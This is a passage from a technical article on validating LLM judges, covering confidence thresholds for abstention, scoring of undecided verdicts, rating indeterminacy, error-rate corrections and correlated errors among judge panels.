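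In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one. Its average confidence in these wrong picks was 0.91, so at least 55% of them must have had a confidence above 0.80. A developer who set the threshold at 0.80 because a review cost a fifth as much as an error would therefore have accepted most of them. A threshold of 0.90 cut wrong picks much further, to about the level of a typed decision model with a veto, but Demir notes that a developer would need labelled data to find that threshold.

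Demir also tried accepting an answer only when two models agreed. The next table shows Gemini 3.8 Flash alone and with Perplexity's Decider as the second model. A review is unnecessary if the correct holding was available. The last two columns give the total penalty per 100 items, counting 1 for each unnecessary review and either 1 or 5 for each wrong citation.

| Method | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost, equal weights | Cost, citations weighted 5 |
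|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 21.4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini and the Decider agree | 9.4% | 12.7% | 22.1 | 59.7 |

Requiring the Decider and Gemini to agree is worthwhile once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review. In law it is probably far more harmful than that, since courts have penalised lawyers for false citations. But the Decider made the same wrong choice in about half of Gemini's errors, so agreement between the two is far from proof that a citation is right. The trade-off would change in ordinary legal work if the correct holding were missing less often than in this test, where it was missing from 31% of items.

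### Do models abstain more when mistakes cost more?

It would be simpler to state the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered questions, stated their confidence and could abstain. The prompt said that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, which varied up to 100. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

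The models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the L/(1 + L) threshold to the stated confidences. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. Yet all ten models still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Applying the right threshold still gives poor results if the stated confidence is too high.

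Rewarding abstention seems to work better than punishing mistakes. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also studied factual questions. Its prompt asked for a confidence number and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile if p − (1 − p) ≥ 0.4, where p is the model's confidence, so p must be at least 70%.

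The table shows the share of the answers each model gave that were wrong. The plain prompt only asked for an answer. In the last column, a program withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence until coverage matched I-CALM's.

| Model | Plain prompt | I-CALM prompt | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
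| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt clearly helped, but the models weren't applying an accurate 70% threshold, since that would have kept errors below 30%. Changing the reward for abstaining affected them far more than changing the penalty for errors, which fits Wang and colleagues' results. The models may respond to the suggestion that abstaining is good without calculating when it would improve their score.

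GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions when asked to state its confidence and 25% when not asked. Without the request, it was also worse at abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong. The task was question answering, but the result makes it more likely that adding a confidence field changes how often a judge chooses "undecided".

### Models have thresholds of their own

A model that doesn't respond to penalties may still use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first recorded how confident GPT-4o was in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using recalibrated token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a prompt urging caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions much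 better than the question's difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By Chow's rule, that threshold is right when a wrong answer loses about 3.3 times as much as a right one earns, although nobody had given the model such a penalty.

To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers edited the activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence, much as in Kumaran's steering experiment on Gemma 4. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. However, the researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the model's best answer and the abstention option, so the edit may have partly changed the model's tendency to abstain directly, instead of changing its estimate of how likely it was to be right.

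Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold stated in the prompt, and report that the models used their confidence to follow this instruction. But Gemma's abstention rate depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. It is safer to have a program compare a judge's confidence with the threshold, because rewording the prompt then doesn't change the rule.

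### Confident errors on conflicting evidence

Even a well-chosen threshold can't stop errors made with the same confidence as correct verdicts, like many of those Xu's panel made on conflicting evidence. Chow's rule explains what is missing. The probability that a directional verdict is right has two parts:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{evidence settles the claim}) \times P(\text{this side} \mid \text{evidence settles the claim})$$

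Suppose there is a 40% chance that the evidence settles a claim, and a 95% chance that the answer is "refuted" if it does. The verdict "refuted" then has only a 38% chance of being right. A judge that reports 95% as its confidence would pass almost any threshold. GPT-6 Luna may have made a similar mistake in Demir's pilot, by rating how well its chosen holding compared with the other four rather than whether any of the five was correct.

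Labelled data would reveal these errors if it included enough conflicting claims, but a single threshold still couldn't separate them from correct verdicts, so the procedure would have to withhold both. If conflicting claims were rare in the labelled data, the threshold could pass the test and then fail when they became more common. Suppose a judge's confident verdicts are wrong on 4% of one-sided claims and on every conflicting claim. If conflicting claims make up 2% of its confident verdicts, the error rate is 5.9%, within a 10% target. If their share rises to 15%, the error rate rises to 18.4%, even with the same judge and threshold.

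A developer can ask the judge separately whether the evidence settles the claim and set a second threshold on that answer. The second threshold helps only if the answer is informative and, like Xu's validator, it may also block correct verdicts. The labelled set used to choose it should contain about the same proportion of conflicting claims as the judge's actual workload.

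## Checking verdicts against human ratings

Developers choose confidence thresholds by comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels, so errors in the labels carry over into the thresholds. Usually, several people label each item, an evaluator combines their labels into one "gold label" (normally the majority's choice), and the judge's score is the share of items on which its verdict matches the gold label.

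A judge can match people often just because one label is common. If people pass 90% of the items, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human raters each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels independently. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.90, so kappa is 0.

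Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. A gap of this size mostly follows from how kappa is calculated, since 65% agreement on two equally common labels always gives a kappa of 0.30, but it still shows that 65% agreement means little on such a task. Two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts when rerun but had severe position bias.

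The measure also has to suit how people will use the verdicts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, a score of 7 or higher meant the response was usable without edits. With ties counted as half right, 25 of the set-ups ordered pairs of responses as the workers did at least 60% of the time. Yet the judges accepted from 3.0% to 97.9% of the responses, while workers accepted 61.1%. Matching the workers' average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than workers on average, but accepted 17 percentage points more of them because many of its scores were close to 7.

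### When the human raters also had to choose

Using a gold label assumes that each item has one right rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which this is false because one rater can find more than one rating reasonable. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater has a single answer but not the same one.

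In an invented example, ten people rate whether the comment "You absolute savage" is toxic. It could be praise between friends or an insult between strangers. Four raters find only "toxic" reasonable, three find only "not toxic" reasonable, and three find both reasonable. If the form has only these two options and the last three raters all pick "not toxic", that label wins by six votes to four and becomes the gold label.

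Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set, which contains every rating that the rater finds reasonable. Seven of the ten response sets would include "toxic" and six would include "not toxic". Their model links these sets to the forced labels:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here θ gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set after careful thought, and O gives the share who pick each forced label. E describes careless errors, and F gives the probability that a rater with a particular response set picks each label. Without careless errors, the ten raters produce:

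$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.3\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

F has rows for "toxic" and "not toxic" and columns for the sets "toxic only", "not toxic only" and "both". The forced labels would be the same if six raters had found only "not toxic" reasonable and nobody had found both reasonable. Unless the form has an option for every possible response set, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced labels, and collecting more forced labels can't show which one is correct.

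Guerdan and colleagues summarise the missing information with one number, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Here β is three out of six, or 0.5. The share of response sets that include "toxic" is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

A judge may agree with people about which labels are reasonable for a comment, but choose "toxic" whenever both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable. Over many runs, it might call a comment toxic 70% of the time when people do so 40% of the time. The usual validation would count that difference as error.

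### Two judges with the same agreement

Forced labels can also make a poor judge look as good as a sound one. In the next invented example, two judges label 100 comments, and for simplicity all raters agree on which labels are reasonable.

| Comments | Reasonable labels | Forced human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | toxic | toxic | 30 toxic | 20 toxic, 10 not toxic |
| 50 | not toxic | not toxic | 50 not toxic | 10 toxic, 40 not toxic |
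| 10 | either | toxic | 10 not toxic | 10 toxic |
| 10 | either | not toxic | 10 toxic | 10 not toxic |

Both judges match 80 of the forced labels and call 40 comments toxic, the same number as the human raters, so both have a kappa of 0.58. But Judge A never gives an unreasonable label, while Judge B gets 20 clear cases wrong.

This matters to a platform that uses the verdicts to block comments. If it wants to block everything that could reasonably count as toxic, Judge A makes 10 mistakes and Judge B makes 30. The numbers of mistakes are the same if it wants to block just the comments for which "toxic" is the only reasonable label.

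### Eleven tasks and nine judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this problem affects the choice of judge. They used nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. Each judge rated every item ten times by choosing a single label and ten times by giving a response set.

The human ratings came from existing datasets, in which people had given only forced labels. The researchers therefore simulated the human response sets by trying a range of values for β, based on the values they had measured in the judges. They ranked the judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the top judge decided which texts to block and estimated how common a property was. For both tasks, an item counted as having the property if at least a chosen share of the response sets included that label.

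Standard validation with forced labels sometimes chose a worse judge than validation with response sets did, and in the worst case that judge performed 31% worse. In one example from the code documentation for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, o3-mini, came only fourth when judges were ranked by forced labels. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), compared five judges on the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation did 34% worse than the one selected with response sets.

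The judges handled unclear items very differently. When they rated the fluency of news summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On the same task, one measure based on forced labels ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

The measure that selected the best judges compares, for each label, the share of human response sets that include it with the share of the judge's response sets that do. It then averages the squared differences. When few raters would have accepted a second label (β below about 0.2 to 0.3), a measure that compared the full distribution of human forced labels with the judge's did nearly as well. Evaluators should therefore keep every rater's label even if they don't collect response sets.

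### What response sets cost and leave open

Guerdan and colleagues expect that response sets may take raters longer when a task has many options. They expect that response sets may be quicker with only two or three options, since a rater who finds two labels reasonable no longer has to pick one, and they call for more research. Researchers can limit the extra work to a sample, because about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate β and select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

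The main weakness of the evidence is that the human response sets were simulated. The study shows that unclear items can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge, but not how often real raters would accept more than one label on these tasks. The model also assumes that raters with the same response set choose among its labels in the same way. It covers only tasks with separate options, not continuous scores.

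Response sets also leave a policy decision to the evaluator. If 40% of raters include "toxic" in their sets, the evaluator still has to decide whether a platform should block the comment. The sets also don't show why a rater found two labels reasonable. Missing context and a vague definition can both cause this, but a developer would fix the first by supplying the context and the second by rewriting the instructions.

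Where possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. The judge needs the same option and instructions. The evaluator then has to score undecided verdicts as well as directional ones.

### How to score undecided verdicts

Three numbers describe a judge that can abstain: the share of its directional verdicts that are right, the share of items on which it gives one (its coverage), and its agreement with people on which items are undecidable. In an invented example, people found a clear answer for 70 of 100 items and judged the other 30 undecidable.

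| Result | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items: right, wrong, undecided | 55, 5, 10 | 38, 2, 30 |
| Undecidable items: took a side, undecided | 10, 20 | 25, 5 |
| Accuracy after dropping all undecided items | 55/60 = 92% | 38/40 = 95% |
| Coverage | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy of all directional verdicts | 55/70 = 79% | 38/65 = 58% |
| Kappa for "undecided" against the rest | 0.52 | −0.25 |

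Judge D would rank first if an evaluator dropped every item that either the people or the judge had left undecided. This removes the 25 undecidable items on which Judge D took a side and the 30 clear items it failed to decide. Judge D does much worse when these items are counted. Its negative kappa means that it agreed with people about which items were undecidable less often than expected by chance.

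Lyu and Thompson found that Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response the same score, so it ordered only 5.1% of the pairs on which workers had a preference. It agreed with the workers on 63.1% of the pairs it ordered, which matches the median score of all 33 set-ups when ties count as half right. When its own ties are also counted as half right, it scores 50.7%, barely better than guessing.

Refusals and unreadable outputs are missing verdicts and don't belong in the undecided count. It also helps to report coverage separately for clear and undecidable items. Judge C took a side on 86% of the clear items and 33% of the undecidable ones, while Judge D took a side on 57% of the clear items and 83% of the undecidable ones.

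### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

People often want an overall figure, such as the share of answers that are good enough. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests can correct this figure for the judge's mistakes if the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 rates 1,000 answers, of which 600 are good. It passes 540 of the good answers and 80 of the 400 bad ones, so it reports that 62% are good. In general, if θ is the true share of good answers, the reported share p is:

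$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.60$$

The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If only 10% of the answers were good, the same judge would rate 27% as good. It overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below 67% and underestimates it when the true share is higher. This makes a weak model and a strong one look more alike than they are.

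Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and show how to calculate its uncertainty. If people labelled m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones to measure the judge's errors, and the judge then rated n new answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

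With 1,000 new answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from 52% to 68%. The interval around the uncorrected 62% is narrower, from 59% to 65%, but it does not account for the judge's errors.

People could instead ignore the judge and label a random sample of 200 new answers themselves. The interval would then be about 53% to 67%, slightly narrower than the corrected interval. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even if it rates unlimited answers and half of them are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

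The Rogan and Gladen correction is more useful when an evaluator can reuse the same labels for several sets of answers. It still works if the share of good answers changes, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A common alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's rate. If half the labelled answers were good, the judge in the example would rate 55% of them good, so the adjustment would be −5 points. If only 10% of the new answers were good, the judge would rate 27% of them good. The adjustment would change that to 22%, while the Rogan and Gladen correction would give 10%. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem if the labelled answers are a random sample of the new ones.

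Some methods aim to correct individual verdicts as well as the total. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to model how a judge's ratings differ from people's, including differences linked to features such as length. The model then estimates the probability that people would give each rating. In comparisons, it treats a tie as the midpoint between preferring one answer and the other. That suits answers of equal quality, but not pairs that people can't compare because information is missing.

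### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new items as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviews of the same scientific paper made similar points. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the estimate assumed that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. With so few labels, one or two more errors can change the corrected rate substantially when similar pairs are rare. If the judge had called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected rate would have been about 2%, but two more errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs would have reduced it to zero.

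A formula can correct a judge's reported fault rate for the faults it misses, but the estimate is imprecise when the judge misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found about a fifth of the known types of fault in customer transactions handled by AI agents. If such a judge reported faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and even that range is rough. On one set of transactions, the judge reported no faults at all, so the formula could not give a useful estimate.

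Comparing two models is even riskier. Suppose 60% of each model's answers are good, but the second model's bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge passes 30% of them, compared with 20% of the first model's. The judge then reports 62% for the first model and 66% for the second. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the error rates measured on the first model, the results are 60% and 66%, and the second model's false lead grows from four points to six.

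Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it judges. Youden's J, the denominator in the Rogan and Gladen formula, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge with a J of 0 is no better than chance at telling good answers from bad. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order.

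Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating any corrected comparison with caution when J is low or differs between the models. In simulations, prediction-powered inference with labels for each model's outputs worked better with weak judges than the Rogan and Gladen correction did. But labelling each model's outputs separately requires much of the work that a shared correction was supposed to save.

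Forced human labels are also a problem for both methods, because the methods correct the judge's rate toward the rate that people would report. If raters had to guess on 30% of the items, the corrected rate includes those guesses, and its interval doesn't reflect the wider range of possible true rates. An "undecided" label avoids this, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend their method to more than two labels. The evaluator then has to estimate how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label, which requires more labelled items.

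### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Validating a judge against other judges would be cheaper than validating it against human ratings. If nine judges made independent mistakes and each was right about 68% of the time, a unanimous verdict would almost certainly be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and their majority label counted as right.

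The judges made many of the same mistakes. Kohli calculated the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, and used it to estimate how many independent votes the k judges were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is useful for choosing which verdicts to review but far from the near certainty that agreement among nine independent judges would give.

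The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. The best member was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a developer would need human labels to know which judge to choose. Weighting votes by accuracy and other established ways of combining them recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

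Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that chose a common minority label counted as wrong. Response sets could show how many of the 51 shared errors were reasonable. Either way, agreement among the judges didn't show what most people would say.

Asking one judge the same question several times does little to improve its accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that errors in repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge had a correlation of at least 0.94 on LLMBar. The smallest judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

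### When to repeat the validation, and what to report

A stronger model can be a worse judge on a particular task. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one was much more accurate on LLMBar (67.8% against 46.3%), but scored lower on a set of technical answers with three possible grades (53.0% against 59.5%). That set had only 200 items, so the drop may be due to chance, but the result doesn't show an improvement. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax-M2, brought no reliable gain on any of four datasets.

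Changing the format can have a similar effect even if the judge stays the same. Lyu and Thompson fine-tuned one version of a judge to score responses one at a time and another to score about five together after seeing examples. The second version ordered the responses more accurately, but its average scores for tasks and occupations agreed less well with workers' averages. The result held for new tasks and workers. The examples and the requested fields also changed, so scoring responses together may not have been the cause.

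An evaluator who changes the judge or the format can repeat the validation on the old labelled items, provided that nobody used those items to tune the prompt. New human labels are necessary if the items have changed, if a different model wrote the answers, or if the new format adds an "undecided" option that the human raters never had.

Several of these studies propose reporting standards. Yang and colleagues' list includes the following items.

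| What to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of valid items, number of readable verdicts and treatment of ties | Scores that cover different items |
| Share of outputs the program could read, and what it did with the rest | Accuracy changes caused by the software |
| Results after swapping the answers and after adding padding | Position and length bias |
| Number of votes and the correlation between their errors | Overrated panels |
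| Paired tests and uncertainty intervals | Differences that may be due to chance |

Unreadable outputs can distort measured accuracy, as they may have in one of Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Two judges debated each verdict, and the weaker judge's accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 32 points. But the program had recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't count how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

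A table of counts would prevent many of these problems. Its rows would be the human labels and its columns the judge's verdicts, with "undecided" and missing verdicts counted separately. Readers could then calculate accuracy, coverage and kappa themselves, and see what the evaluator did with the undecided items.
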